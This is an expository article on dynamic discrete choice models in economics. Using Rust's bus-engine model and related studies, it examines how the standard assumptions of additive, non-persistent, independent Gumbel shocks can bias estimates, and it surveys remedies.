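# How restrictive are additive, independent extreme-value shocks in dynamic choice models?

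## The model and its three assumptions about unobserved shocks

Dynamic discrete choice models are statistical models of people who repeatedly choose from a short list of actions, knowing that each choice affects what they will face later. For example, a worker might stay in a job for years and then retire, or a firm might renew a patent twice and then let it lapse. An economist who observes such a sequence assumes that the chooser was pursuing some goal over time, and infers from the choices what that goal was.

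The main reason for doing this is to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has seen yet. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past data cannot directly show the effect of a lower one. Researchers instead used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, and then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other rates.

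No data set records everything that influenced a choice, so the modeller has to include unobserved influences, usually called shocks, and assume something about how they behave. Most modellers make the same three assumptions: shocks add to utility, they do not persist, and they follow independent Gumbel distributions, which are bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. A model with all three is a dynamic logit. Machine-learning researchers use the same choice formula when they infer a reward function from demonstrations, so the restrictions these assumptions impose in economics have counterparts there.

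### The decision problem

Start with a chooser whose situation the researcher sees completely. In each period the chooser is in a state x and picks an action a from a finite set. The action brings a period utility u(x,a), and the next state x' then arrives with probability p(x'|x,a). The chooser weights next period's value by a discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, and wants the largest expected discounted sum of utilities. The standard way to solve this is the Bellman equation:

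V(x) = max over a of [ u(x,a) + β Σ p(x'|x,a) V(x') ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. V(x) is the value of being in state x and acting as well as possible from then on. V appears on both sides of the equation, but because β is below 1, exactly one function V satisfies it. A computer can find that function by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The term in brackets is the value of each action, and the best action is the one with the largest value.

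*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) provides the standard example. It studies Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine or replaced it with a rebuilt one. The observed state x is the mileage since the last replacement. Keeping the engine costs c(x), which rises with mileage. This cost includes the month's maintenance and running costs, plus Zurcher's allowance for customers lost because of breakdowns. Replacing the engine costs a lump sum RC and resets the mileage to zero. So u(x,keep) = −c(x) and u(x,replace) = −RC − c(0), and the task is to infer RC and the function c from about ten years of monthly odometer readings and repair records. Zurcher also knew things that the odometer does not show. For example, a large negative shock to keeping the engine could represent a component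 failure that has just sent the bus into the shop.

### Why the model needs shocks

Without unobserved shocks, the Bellman equation gives a single best action in every state, except for ties at knife-edge parameter values. In the bus model, Zurcher would keep every engine below some cutoff mileage and replace every engine above it. Shum's *Lecture notes* gives a hypothetical example of two buses at 20,000 miles, where Zurcher replaces one engine and keeps the other. No cutoff can produce both decisions, so the data have probability zero whatever the values of RC and c. A researcher therefore can't estimate these parameters by finding the values that make the data most probable.

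The real records are much further from a cutoff than this. Rust reports replacements at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. A separate cutoff for each type of bus would not explain this spread, because replacements among the 1975 GMC buses alone range from 121,300 to 387,300 miles.

Rust rightly argues that it is internally inconsistent to solve the model without shocks and then add a random error to the predicted action. The researcher would infer Zurcher's costs by assuming that he optimizes, while explaining his actual decisions as random departures from the optimum. A chooser who knows that circumstances will vary next month also has a reason to keep options open, which the values in such a model leave out.

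Rust's alternative is to treat the shock as part of the state: something the chooser sees before acting and the researcher never sees. Write ε for the list of current shocks and U(x,ε,a) for the total payoff. The Bellman equation becomes

V(x,ε) = max over a of ( U(x,ε,a) + β E[ V(x',ε') | x,ε,a ] )

Zurcher's choice is deterministic given x and ε. It looks random only to someone who sees x but not ε, and the conditional choice probability P(a|x) is the probability of drawing shocks for which action a is best.

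The model is close to unusable in this general form. V depends on unobserved continuous variables, and computing P(a|x) requires integrating over a region of shocks whose boundary depends on the unknown V. Each of the three assumptions removes part of this difficulty.

### Additive separability

U(x,ε,a) = u(x,a) + ε(a)

Each action has its own shock, which raises or lowers the payoff from that action by an amount that does not interact with the observed state. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, include in this assumption that each shock has mean zero and can take any value on the real line. The second condition guarantees that every action has positive probability in every state, so no observed choice can reduce the probability of the whole data set to zero.

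When shocks are additive and the future term does not depend on the current shock (the next assumption), the chooser takes the action with the largest v(x,a) + ε(a). Here v(x,a) is the choice-specific value, which is period utility plus the discounted expected value of what follows. This rule has the same form as the static random utility models that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s for one-off choices, with v in place of u. Choice probabilities then depend only on differences between the values of actions.

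If the shocks are not additive, the researcher has to work out which action has the highest value for each possible draw of the shocks. Aguirregabiria and Mira's example is Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin's model of young men's careers, in which the shock enters an exponential wage formula and so multiplies the wage. In such a model, some actions can have probability zero at some parameter values, which complicates estimation.

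### Conditional independence

p(x',ε'|x,ε,a) = g(ε'|x') p(x'|x,a)

The left side is the joint probability density of next period's state and shocks, given this period's state, shocks and action. The model assumes that this density splits into two factors, neither of which contains the current shock ε. Today's shock therefore does not help predict the next state if we know today's state and action, and it does not help predict the next shock if we know the next state. The distribution g can vary with x', so shocks can be larger for old buses than for new ones, but many applications use the same g for every state.

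In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, the working paper that contains the proofs, Rust (1985) points out that it would be enough for the joint density of x' and the next shock not to depend on the current shock, ε. This condition is weaker because it lets the next shock depend on the current state and action as well as on x'.

This assumption does most of the heavy lifting. Since ε carries no news about the future, the expected future value depends only on x and a, and the researcher can average the shocks out of the Bellman equation once and for all:

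v(x,a) = u(x,a) + β Σ p(x'|x,a) W(x'), where W(x') = E[ max over a' of ( v(x',a') + ε'(a') ) ]

Here W(x') is the expected value of the best action in state x', before the chooser has seen the shocks there. The unknown function now depends only on the observed state. Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles, so for the buses the unknown is a list of 90 values, which his IBM PC computed in about a minute. If the two shocks had to be state variables, each on a coarse grid of 20 values, there would be 36,000 states. Unless the problem has special structure to exploit, the number of steps in each round of policy iteration, the fast solution method, grows with the cube of the number of states, so each round would take about 64 million times as many steps.

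The second gain is a simpler likelihood, the probability of the data as a function of the parameters. Under conditional independence, it is a product over periods, with one factor P(a|x) for the choice and one factor p(x'|x,a) for the move to the next state, so the researcher can estimate the mileage process first and Zurcher's costs afterwards. If shocks persisted, earlier choices would contain information about the current shock, and the product would become an integral over the whole history of shocks. That history can be long, since some of the buses have records of more than 115 months without a replacement. Methods exist that break such integrals into manageable pieces, but Rawat and Rust call them burdensome for estimation.

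### Independent Gumbel shocks

Pr( ε(a) ≤ z ) = exp( −exp( −(z/σ + γ) ) ), independently for each action a

The scale σ is the same for all actions and gives each shock a standard deviation of about 1.28σ. The constant γ, about 0.577, serves only to make the mean zero.

Nothing so far has needed a particular distribution. The averaged Bellman equation above holds for normal shocks, or for any others with finite means. What the Gumbel distribution adds is that both remaining integrals turn into formulas. The first is the softmax rule, which economists call multinomial logit:

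P(a|x) = exp( v(x,a)/σ ) / Σ exp( v(x,a')/σ )

The second is the log-sum value, the expected value of the best action:

W(x) = σ log Σ exp( v(x,a)/σ )

Both sums run over the actions available in state x. The formulas exist because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is also a Gumbel variable, even when their centres differ. Normal variables lack this property, and Rust gives this as their drawback. His case for the Gumbel is that it saves computer time.

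If keeping an engine is worth 2 units more than replacing it, the probability of replacement is about 2 per cent with σ = 0.5, 12 per cent with σ = 1 and 27 per cent with σ = 2. As σ shrinks to zero, the rule becomes deterministic again, with all the probability on the best action. At σ = 1, the log-sum value is 0.13 above the value of keeping, because in some months the shocks will make replacement the better choice and Zurcher can then replace the engine. The gain would be 0.69 if the two actions were worth the same. The assumed shocks therefore affect the estimates through both the probabilities the model assigns to choices and the amount the chooser expects to gain from future choices.

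The two formulas are also related, since P(a|x) is the derivative of W(x) with respect to v(x,a). If the value of one action rises slightly, the expected value of the best action rises by that amount times the probability of choosing that action. Rust's working paper uses this relation for general shock distributions, and it gives the softmax when W is the log-sum.

A less familiar consequence of Gumbel shocks is that the average shock to an action, when the chooser takes it, is −σ log P(a|x), which is large for rare actions. If the model gives replacement a 2 per cent chance and Zurcher replaces anyway, the model implies a favourable shock of 3.9σ on average, about three standard deviations. The derivation gives no evidence on whether real unobserved circumstances follow this pattern, which is an empirical question.

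Replacing the Gumbel distribution with another takes little extra work when there are two actions, because only the difference between the two shocks matters for the choice and a one-dimensional integral is quick to compute. With more actions, the integrals have more dimensions, and the computer has to evaluate them in every state, on every pass through the Bellman equation, for every trial value of the parameters. Keane and Wolpin had five actions with correlated normal shocks, so they simulated the integrals and interpolated between states. Computers are much faster now, but Rawat and Rust still describe both the Gumbel assumption and conditional independence as restrictive, and still explain their use by the computation they save. Their use in most applied work is therefore weak evidence that they are true.

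### The order in which to check them

Anyone specifying such a model or judging estimates from one should check additivity first, because the other checks presuppose it. If an unobserved influence changes how much the chooser cares about mileage or money, a single additive shock per action is the wrong way to model it, and refining the shock's distribution will not fix that. The second check is whether the influence behind the shock lasts beyond one period or helps predict the next state. Independence across actions and closeness to a Gumbel distribution are worth checking only after these two.

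The next step is to separate choices about the scale and zero point of utility that only fix units from those that change predictions. One can then ask how much the inferred utilities depend on the assumed distribution, test the Gumbel form, and re-estimate with alternatives. If the data cannot determine the distribution, the honest result is a range of answers. Users of reward learning also need to check what the softmax rule implies about the demonstrator's mistakes, and how an error in that description affects the learned reward.

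## What is excluded when shocks can only add to utility

Additivity by itself rules out almost nothing. Take any payoff U(x,ε,a), however the shock enters it, and let u(x,a) be the average of that payoff over the shocks that can occur in state x. Call the remainder η(a). Then

U(x,ε,a) = u(x,a) + η(a), with E[ η(a) | x ] = 0

which is a period utility plus one mean-zero shock for each action. If the original shocks satisfied conditional independence, the new ones do too, because tomorrow's η depends only on tomorrow's state and tomorrow's ε. The chooser faces the same payoffs as before and makes the same choices. The argument needs only that the averages exist. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, give u(x,a) this same meaning, the expected payoff in an observed state.

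After the rewriting, the spread and shape of η, and its correlation across actions, generally change with the state x. The general model allows for this because g can depend on the state, but the usual softmax formula has a single σ for all states. The restriction comes from assuming both that shocks add to utility and that they have the same distribution in every state, whether the bus is new or old and whether the worker is rich or poor.

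The rewriting also makes both u(x,a) and the distribution of η depend on how the original shocks were distributed. If a policy changes that distribution, for example by stabilizing prices, estimates from before the change may no longer apply, even though tastes are the same.

### Shocks that do not fit

The simplest excluded case is a price or taste that multiplies a state variable and is redrawn every period. If the price of maintenance varies from month to month, a high price adds much more to the cost of running an old engine than a new one. Aguirregabiria and Mira describe the same problem for retirement. If shocks are additive and their distribution is fixed, unobserved differences in how much people value consumption cannot explain who retires early, and a worker considering retirement is certain how much she will value consumption later. They warn that this can distort the estimate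 of her risk aversion.

An additive shock cannot capture a shock to income when people are risk-averse, because the same change in income affects utility less when consumption is higher. In *The Structural Estimation of Behavioral Models*, Keane, Todd and Wolpin (2011) present a model of married women's employment in which the household consumes the husband's income plus the wife's wage if she works, minus childcare costs. Part of the wage offer is unobserved, so the shock enters utility through the budget. Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, the wage offer is 20 and there are no childcare costs. Raising the offer by 5 then increases the utility of working by 0.118 if the husband earns 20, but by only 0.049 if he earns 80. Keane and colleagues remark that non-additive errors arise naturally once a model fully specifies payoffs and constraints, which suggests that modellers who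 use additive shocks have often left out the budget.

A single event can also change the payoffs of several actions. A spell of bad health might cut a worker's potential wage by 10 per cent in both office and manual jobs. The gap between the two wages then shrinks by 2 if they are 60 and 40, but by only 1 for a less skilled worker whose wages are 30 and 20. Additive shocks with a fixed distribution cannot reproduce this effect, even if they are correlated across actions, because its size depends on the worker's skill. Similarly, Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) point out in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* that unobserved demand shocks do not enter firms' profits additively in a standard model of competing products.

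Finally, noise may grow with the stakes. Most people would notice a ten-minute saving on a half-hour trip more than on a five-hour one. With additive noise and a utility that is linear in time, the saving has the same effect on both choices. *Circumventing the problem of the scale* (Fosgerau and Bierlaire, 2007) multiplies utility by the shock instead. If V(a) is the (negative) utility of action a, the probability of choosing a is then proportional to (−V(a)) raised to the power −λ, where a larger λ means less noise. With λ = 5 and travel time as the only cost, a traveller picks a 20-minute route over a 30-minute one 88 per cent of the time, but a 300-minute route over a 310-minute one only 54 per cent of the time.

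They compared the two forms on surveys in which people chose between hypothetical trips. On Danish data, the multiplicative form raised the log-likelihood by 172 points for train users, 297 for bus users and 766 for car drivers. These gains are large, since both forms have the same number of parameters and a gain of about 2 points is usually enough to justify adding one. Even the simplest multiplicative model fit better than additive models that allowed tastes to differ between people. The Swiss results were mixed. In one study of a proposed high-speed train, the multiplicative form fit better in 10 of 16 specifications, but the additive form fit better by 31 points in the richest one. Noise that grows with the stakes seems to be common in this kind of survey but not universal, and none of these surveys involved dynamic choices.

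### When more risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

Fixed noise also causes problems when a parameter changes the size of utility differences. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) considers a choice between 5 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability 0.1 and 1 dollar otherwise. Utility is c^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where c is the payment and ω measures risk aversion. Without shocks, anyone with ω above 0.19 prefers the certain payment. In a logit with σ = 1, the probability of taking the gamble falls to 22 per cent at ω = 0.75, then rises to 33 per cent at ω = 2 and 44 per cent at ω = 5.

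This happens because a higher ω shrinks the utility differences between these payments while the spread of the shocks stays the same, so choice probabilities move towards one half. Two very different levels of risk aversion can then imply the same choice probability. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects independent, identically distributed additive shocks generally, not only Gumbel ones, for standard utility functions and any pair of gambles that can be ordered by risk aversion.

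Their alternative puts the shock on ω. On experimental data from 253 people, the estimate of ω was 0.66 with additive shocks and 0.75 with a shock on ω. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. We can't tell from this comparison alone which model is right, but the additive estimate is lower, and the gap is larger for the most risk-averse participants, as the theory predicts. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) accepts the criticism but argues that it may demand too much of choice models. The criticism is at least a reason to plot the choice probabilities against ω before trusting an estimate of risk aversion from a dynamic model.

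### A bus with an uncertain maintenance price

A simple version of the bus problem shows what happens to the inferred costs. Suppose that Zurcher is myopic (β = 0) and that each month's maintenance cost is the mileage x times a price θ + sL, where L is a fresh draw from the standard logistic distribution and s sets the spread. Zurcher sees the price before he decides whether to replace the engine, but the researcher does not see it. Replacement costs RC, and a new engine needs no maintenance.

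He replaces when (θ + sL)x is greater than RC. The probability of this is

P(replace|x) = Λ( θ/s − RC/(s·x) ), where Λ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Now suppose a researcher fits a standard logit, in which the log-odds of replacement are (c(x) − RC)/σ, and lets the cost function c take any shape. To express the estimates in money, the researcher uses workshop accounts, which give RC and the average cost of keeping an engine at mileages 5 and 10. With θ = 1, RC = 5 and s = 0.3, these figures imply σ = 3. The last two columns show the effect of then raising the replacement cost to 10.

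| Mileage | True average cost | Replacement probability | Cost inferred by the logit | True probability at RC = 10 | Logit prediction at RC = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.84 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.92 | 12.5 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.95 | 13.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The true cost rises in a straight line, but the inferred cost is 15 − 50/x, which flattens out and never reaches 15. Old engines cost much more to run on average than middle-aged ones, but their cost is also much less predictable, so Zurcher sometimes has a good reason to keep one. The researcher would instead conclude that old engines cost hardly more to run. The logit fits the original data perfectly but mispredicts the response to a higher replacement cost at three of the four mileages.

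Part of the flattening occurs because a logistic price is negative about 3 per cent of the time, which is unrealistic. But the problem remains even if the price is always positive. If the logarithm of the price is logistic instead, each doubling of mileage adds the same amount to the log-odds. With the spread set to give the same probabilities at 5 and 10, the inferred costs would be 5, 10, 15 and 20, still far from the true line.

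### Signs of the problem in data

If the utility function can take any shape, researchers cannot detect this failure from choice probabilities alone. Magnac and Thesmar prove that once the researcher fixes the shock distribution, the discount factor, and the utilities and future values of one reference action, exactly one set of remaining utilities reproduces the observed choices, so a good fit is not evidence that the scale is constant.

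A researcher can detect the problem when something else identifies the utilities, such as a restriction on their shape. With linear costs and σ = 3, the logit predicts that Zurcher would keep an engine at mileage 40 about once in 117,000 months, but in the example he does so about once in twenty. More generally, too many apparently bad decisions where the stakes are highest suggest that the noise grows with the state. If it does, estimating the same utility function separately on low-mileage and high-mileage buses should give smaller coefficients for the high-mileage buses, because the logit measures coefficients relative to the noise.

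Variation in a known payoff gives a sharper check. In a myopic logit, raising RC by 5 lowers the log-odds of replacement by the same amount at every mileage. In the example, the log-odds fall by 3.3 at mileage 5 but by only 0.4 at mileage 40. If the chooser is forward-looking, the logit no longer predicts equal shifts, because a change in RC also affects future values. The researcher then has to solve the model at both values of RC and compare predicted with observed responses.

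Records of costs or wages can also help test the assumption of equal spread. If repair bills vary more for old buses than for new ones, and Zurcher knows roughly what the bill will be before he decides, that assumption is doubtful even before anyone estimates a choice model.

### Remedies and what they cost

The best remedy is to observe the missing influence. With a monthly record of maintenance prices, the modeller could move the price from ε into x. Aguirregabiria and Mira argue more generally that additivity may not be too restrictive when the observed states are rich enough. But adding observed variables enlarges the state space, and often the data do not exist.

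Failing that, the researcher can let the scale depend on the state. This keeps both closed forms of the dynamic logit, with σ(x) in place of σ. In the bus example, σ(x) = s·x recovers the true choice probabilities exactly. The state-dependent scale also changes how much a forward-looking Zurcher expects to gain from waiting to see the price. At a given choice probability, that gain is proportional to the scale, so at mileage 40 it is four times the gain in a logit with σ = 3.

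Choices identify only the ratio of value differences to the shock scale σ(x), so a nonlinear cost with constant noise can fit the same data as a linear cost with noise that grows with x. Magnac and Thesmar note that the model is even further from being identified when the shock distribution depends on x. To separate the shape of the cost from changes in noise, a researcher has to assume a formula for σ(x) or find variation in a payoff whose size is known. A related problem arises when the shock scale differs between groups of people, because their estimated utilities are then in different units.

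The multiplicative form of Fosgerau and Bierlaire is more specific and makes noise proportional to utility. It requires the modeller to know the sign of utility in advance, which is natural for travel costs but awkward for a job that someone might like or dislike. The usual formula for the money value of a change also no longer applies, so the modeller has to compute an integral numerically.

Random coefficients describe the source of the noise directly. If the coefficient θ in period utility is redrawn each period from a distribution F, and additive Gumbel shocks remain as well, the averaged Bellman equation becomes

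W(x) = ∫ σ log Σ exp( [ u(x,a;θ) + β Σ p(x'|x,a) W(x') ]/σ ) dF(θ)

The sum outside the square brackets runs over actions and the one inside over next states. The coefficient does not become a state variable, because today's draw does not help predict tomorrow's. But the integral over θ reintroduces much of the computation that Gumbel shocks avoid, and the modeller has to choose F. In the bus example, this means deciding whether prices can be negative. Persistent tastes, the subject of *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2022), violate conditional independence and need other methods.

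Dropping the Gumbel shocks and keeping only the random coefficient is riskier, because an option that is worse at every value of the coefficient then has probability zero. It may also rule out Hotz and Miller's popular shortcut, which recovers value differences from choice probabilities without solving the model. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that Kristensen, Nesheim and de Paula showed the shortcut can work without additivity. However, it requires shocks that can produce every possible combination of payoffs across actions, which a single random coefficient cannot do when there are several actions.

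A researcher who observes a continuous choice alongside the discrete one can learn more about the shock. Bruneel-Zupanc (2025), in *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models*, uses the example of people who decide whether to work and how much to consume. The same unobserved taste for consumption can affect both decisions, and it need not enter utility additively. If workers consume more than non-workers, this may be because work raises consumption or because people who like to consume choose to work. Earlier researchers often settled this question of selection by assumption, either by having people decide about work before they learn their taste for consumption or by dividing consumption into a few discrete levels, each with its own additive shock.

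Bruneel-Zupanc instead uses last period's employment. If switching between work and non-work is costly, past employment affects whether someone works now, but it should not directly affect consumption given current employment, other observed characteristics and lasting differences between people. The method also requires consumption to rise strictly with the shock and people to keep the same rank in the consumption distribution whether they work or not. Separating out the lasting differences needs more than six observations per person.

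In return, the researcher can estimate the decision rules without solving the model. In a simple test case, this was hundreds of times faster than the best alternative. The most doubtful condition is probably the one on past employment. Someone who worked last year may have taken on spending commitments that outlast the job, and unless the data record those commitments, past employment would affect consumption directly.

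## What is excluded when shocks do not persist or predict future states

Conditional independence combines two restrictions on today's shock, and each can fail without the other:

p(x'|x,ε,a) = p(x'|x,a): the shock does not help predict the next state.

p(ε'|x',x,ε,a) = g(ε'|x'): the shocks have no memory.

Breakdowns can still become more common as mileage rises, as *Nested Fixed Point*, an online teaching chapter on the bus model, points out.

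### A shock that predicts the next state

Suppose a faulty component keeps a bus in the shop for most of a month. If faults occur independently from month to month, the shocks do not persist. But a bus in the shop covers fewer miles, so the shock still helps predict the next odometer reading.

Suppose that at a given mileage one bus in five develops such a fault. A sound bus adds 4,000 miles in the month and a faulty one adds 1,000. Zurcher replaces 5 per cent of the sound engines and half of the faulty ones. If he kept every engine, the buses would add 3,400 miles on average. The buses whose engines he keeps add about 3,650 on average, because he has replaced many of the faulty engines. The researcher can estimate p(x'|x,keep) only from the buses whose engines Zurcher keeps.

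The estimate is therefore about 7 per cent too high, and it also depends on Zurcher's behaviour. If engines became more expensive and he kept more of the faulty ones, the measured mileage process would change even though faults were no more common. Estimating the mileage process first and the costs afterwards is no longer reliable.

### Shocks with memory

Norets (2009), in *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables*, names ability, productivity, health and tastes as influences that probably persist. A worker who finds work unpleasant this year because of bad health will often find it unpleasant next year too, even if the data don't record health. Similarly, a demonstrator in reward learning may repeat a mistake.

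Persistent shocks also change the chooser's decisions. Let z be the persistent part of the shock to keeping an engine, and suppose its value next month is z' = ρz + fresh noise, where ρ measures persistence. A fault that costs 1 unit today will cost ρ on average next month, ρ² the month after, and so on. If the engine stays in service, the expected discounted total is 1/(1 − βρ), where β is the discount factor. This is nearly 7 when ρ = 0.85 and β is close to 1. Zurcher might tolerate a fault for one month but replace the engine if he expects the fault to last.

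A researcher who assumes that all faults are temporary needs larger shocks to explain the same decisions. Because the dynamic logit measures costs relative to σ, the scale of the shocks, the estimated costs will tend to be too small.

### How hidden traits imitate effects of time

Suppose two equally large groups of workers start a job together. Each period, people in the first group leave with probability 0.1 and people in the second with probability 0.5. These probabilities never change, and the researcher can't see who belongs to which group.

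In the first period, 30 per cent of the workers leave. Most of them come from the second group, so 64 per cent of those who remain belong to the first. The pooled exit rate in the second period is therefore 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.243. The same sorting occurs before the third period.

| Period | Share of remaining workers with exit probability 0.1 | Pooled exit rate | Inferred value of staying rather than leaving |
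|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.243 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.194 | 1.42 |

Staying is worth 2.20 to everyone in the first group and nothing to everyone in the second, in every period. The last column comes from a myopic logit with σ = 1 and time in the job as the observed state. In these estimates, the job appears to become more attractive the longer people stay, perhaps because they acquire skills that other employers do not value. The estimates rise because of dynamic selection, in which people in the second group tend to leave sooner and the first group makes up a growing share of those who remain.

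The logit fits these exit rates exactly but predicts wrongly if something interrupts the sorting. If the employer paid everyone enough to stay for the first two periods, both groups would reach the third period intact and 30 per cent would then leave, whereas the logit predicts 19 per cent.

The same mechanism can produce an estimated switching cost where none exists. Suppose people choose between options A and B every period, and the two groups pick A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, regardless of what they chose before. Then 76 per cent of those who chose A last period choose it again, compared with 57 per cent of those who chose B. Fitting a myopic logit with a switching cost to these choices would give an estimate of 0.43σ for that cost.

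Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe separating true from spurious dynamics of this sort as a key problem in identifying dynamic models. The kind of persistence the researcher allows also matters. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* recounts a dispute about why women who work one year tend to work the next. The consensus attributed much of this pattern to lasting differences between women, but in 1999 Dean Hyslop found that these differences mattered much less once he also let the shocks be correlated over time.

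### The size of the bias in simulations

In *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating Dynamic Microeconomic Models*, Blevins (2011) gave each engine a hidden condition that raises running costs, reduces monthly mileage and persists with ρ = 0.8. The condition violates both restrictions. He simulated 25 data sets, each with 100 buses over 100 months, and estimated the costs with and without the hidden condition.

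When the researcher ignored the engines' hidden condition, the estimated replacement cost averaged 5.34 instead of the true 7, and the estimated cost of mileage averaged 0.57 instead of 1. If the hidden condition had only added noise, both estimates should have shrunk in the same proportion, but the replacement cost fell by 24 per cent and the mileage cost by 43 per cent. Selection can explain the difference, because engines that reach a high mileage are disproportionately good ones. The replacement rate therefore rises too slowly with mileage, and the researcher underestimates how much mileage costs.

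Including the hidden condition brought the averages to 6.89 and 0.99, but the estimated replacement cost then varied about five times as much across data sets.

A simulation in Norets (2009), *Implementation of Bayesian Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, gives a different pattern. With ρ = 0.85, the dynamic logit estimated a replacement cost of 3.1 instead of 10 and a mileage cost of 0.0009 instead of 0.003. Both estimates are about 30 per cent of the true values, so the error looks like a harmless change of units, although the mileage cost estimate was very imprecise.

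The logit's predicted replacement probabilities were too low at low mileage and much too high at high mileage. When Norets repeated the comparison on data simulated with independent Gumbel shocks, the logit and the model with persistent normal shocks gave nearly the same probabilities. This suggests that persistence caused the earlier gap, rather than the difference between normal and Gumbel shocks.

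In a preliminary draft of *Dynamic Discrete Choice Copula Models*, Shephard (2026) simulates workers who choose between two occupations and earn more in an occupation they have worked in before. With independent shocks, 40 per cent of workers switch occupation between the first and second periods, compared with 21 per cent when shocks are strongly persistent. The share of workers in each occupation hardly differs between the two cases, so a researcher who matches only these shares would miss the persistence. When Shephard fits a model with independent shocks to data with positive persistence, the model overestimates the return to experience.

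### Remedies and what they still assume

The cheapest remedy is to assume a small number of permanent types. Each person belongs to one type for life, knows which one, and behaves according to a dynamic logit with that type's utilities. If π_k is the share of type k, the probability of one person's record is

Σ π_k Π P_k(a|x) p(x'|x,a)

where the sum runs over types and the product over periods. The researcher has to solve the model once for each type, so three types take about three times as much work as one. Norets cites Keane and Wolpin's 1997 study of young men's careers as an example of this approach.

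Whether researchers can identify the types from data depends on what they assume is constant. In the job example, three exit rates are just enough to recover the three unknowns: the share of one group and the two exit probabilities. This works only because neither probability changes over time; otherwise, many other mixtures would fit equally well. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, study what choice data can establish about such types without assuming a functional form.

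When the data begin in mid-career, workers of different types have already sorted into different jobs, so the model must let each type's share vary with the first observed state.

Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller's 2011 method reduces the computation by using Hotz and Miller's shortcut, which avoids solving the full model at every step. The researcher starts with a guess at each type's behaviour and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each type. For instance, someone who has stayed in the job for three periods belongs to the low-exit group with probability 0.85. The researcher then uses these probabilities as weights to re-estimate each type's choices and utilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

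Permanent types cannot represent an illness that begins halfway through the record. Arcidiacono and Miller's method can also handle hidden states that change over time. So can the models in Connault's *Hidden Rust Models* (2014), where every variable is discrete and the shocks are usually still independent and Gumbel once the hidden state is known. *A Simple Estimator for Dynamic Models with Serially Correlated Unobservables* (Hu, Shum and colleagues, 2017) also requires discrete variables but assumes no particular form for the hidden state's distribution or how it changes over time.

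A continuous shock that drifts over time requires a larger state space and an integral over the shock's whole history, both of which conditional independence avoids. Norets notes that this integral can have more than 200 dimensions for the bus data.

Norets simulates the hidden path along with the parameters. For each month, the algorithm draws a value advantage for keeping the engine, which is positive if Zurcher kept it and negative if he replaced it. It then draws a path for z that fits these advantages, then parameters that fit both, and repeats these steps. After many rounds, the draws show which parameter values are plausible given the data and the researcher's prior beliefs. To save time, the algorithm applies the Bellman equation only once per round and reuses future values from earlier rounds with similar parameters. Even so, at the speed Norets reports, a million draws would have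 taken nearly six days on a 2002 PC.

In his bus model, z follows the autoregressive rule above with normal noise and returns to zero when Zurcher installs a new engine. The model also includes a shock that does not persist, and z cannot affect mileage, so the model relaxes only one of the two restrictions. Blevins relaxes both by tracking many simulated hidden states for each bus and giving more weight to those that better predict the observed mileage and choices.

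Reich (2018), in *Divide and Conquer*, avoids random simulation by splitting the large integral into a chain of small ones. The idea is easiest to see by working backwards from the last month. Let L(z) be the probability of the choices from this month onwards when the hidden state is z. Leaving out the mileage terms,

L(z) = P(a|x,z) ∫ L_next(z') f(z'|z) dz'

where L_next is the same function for the following month and f is the density of next month's hidden state. The computer evaluates each integral at a few values of z and interpolates between them. With 20 values and 200 months, the chain takes roughly 80,000 evaluations for each trial of the parameters, whereas a full grid over all possible paths would have 20 to the power 200 points. This works well when z has only one or two dimensions and next month's value depends only on this month's. The researcher still has to choose f.

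*Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics* (Chen, 2025) replaced the usual autoregressive rule for the latent state with bounds in a model of car purchases. The price elasticities changed by at most 15 per cent, but the estimated benefit to German consumers of a larger electric-vehicle subsidy changed by up to 103 per cent.

### Persistence in the bus data

Three of these works re-estimated the bus model on the same 37 GMC buses from 1975. Arrows show the change from independent to persistent shocks. The running costs are in different units.

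| Work | Persistence | Replacement cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norets | −0.18 to 0.15 across six runs | 9.6 to 11.3 | 0.0022 to 0.0029 |
| Blevins | 0.986 | 8.53 → 8.76 | 0.540 → 0.566 |
| Shephard | about 0.7 (rank correlation) | 10.08 → 10.40 | 2.29 → 2.49 |

Norets found no strong evidence that shocks persist, but his estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. The posterior probability that ρ, which measures persistence, is positive was between 0.54 and 0.66, and the posterior standard deviation of ρ was between 0.29 and 0.49. His estimates of replacement costs are close to 10 partly because he centred his prior there.

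Shephard reports, without giving figures, that Reich's estimate of persistence was also positive, large and imprecise, but that Reich's cost estimates differed substantially from those of the model with independent shocks. Shephard's own cost estimates rose by only 3 and 8 per cent.

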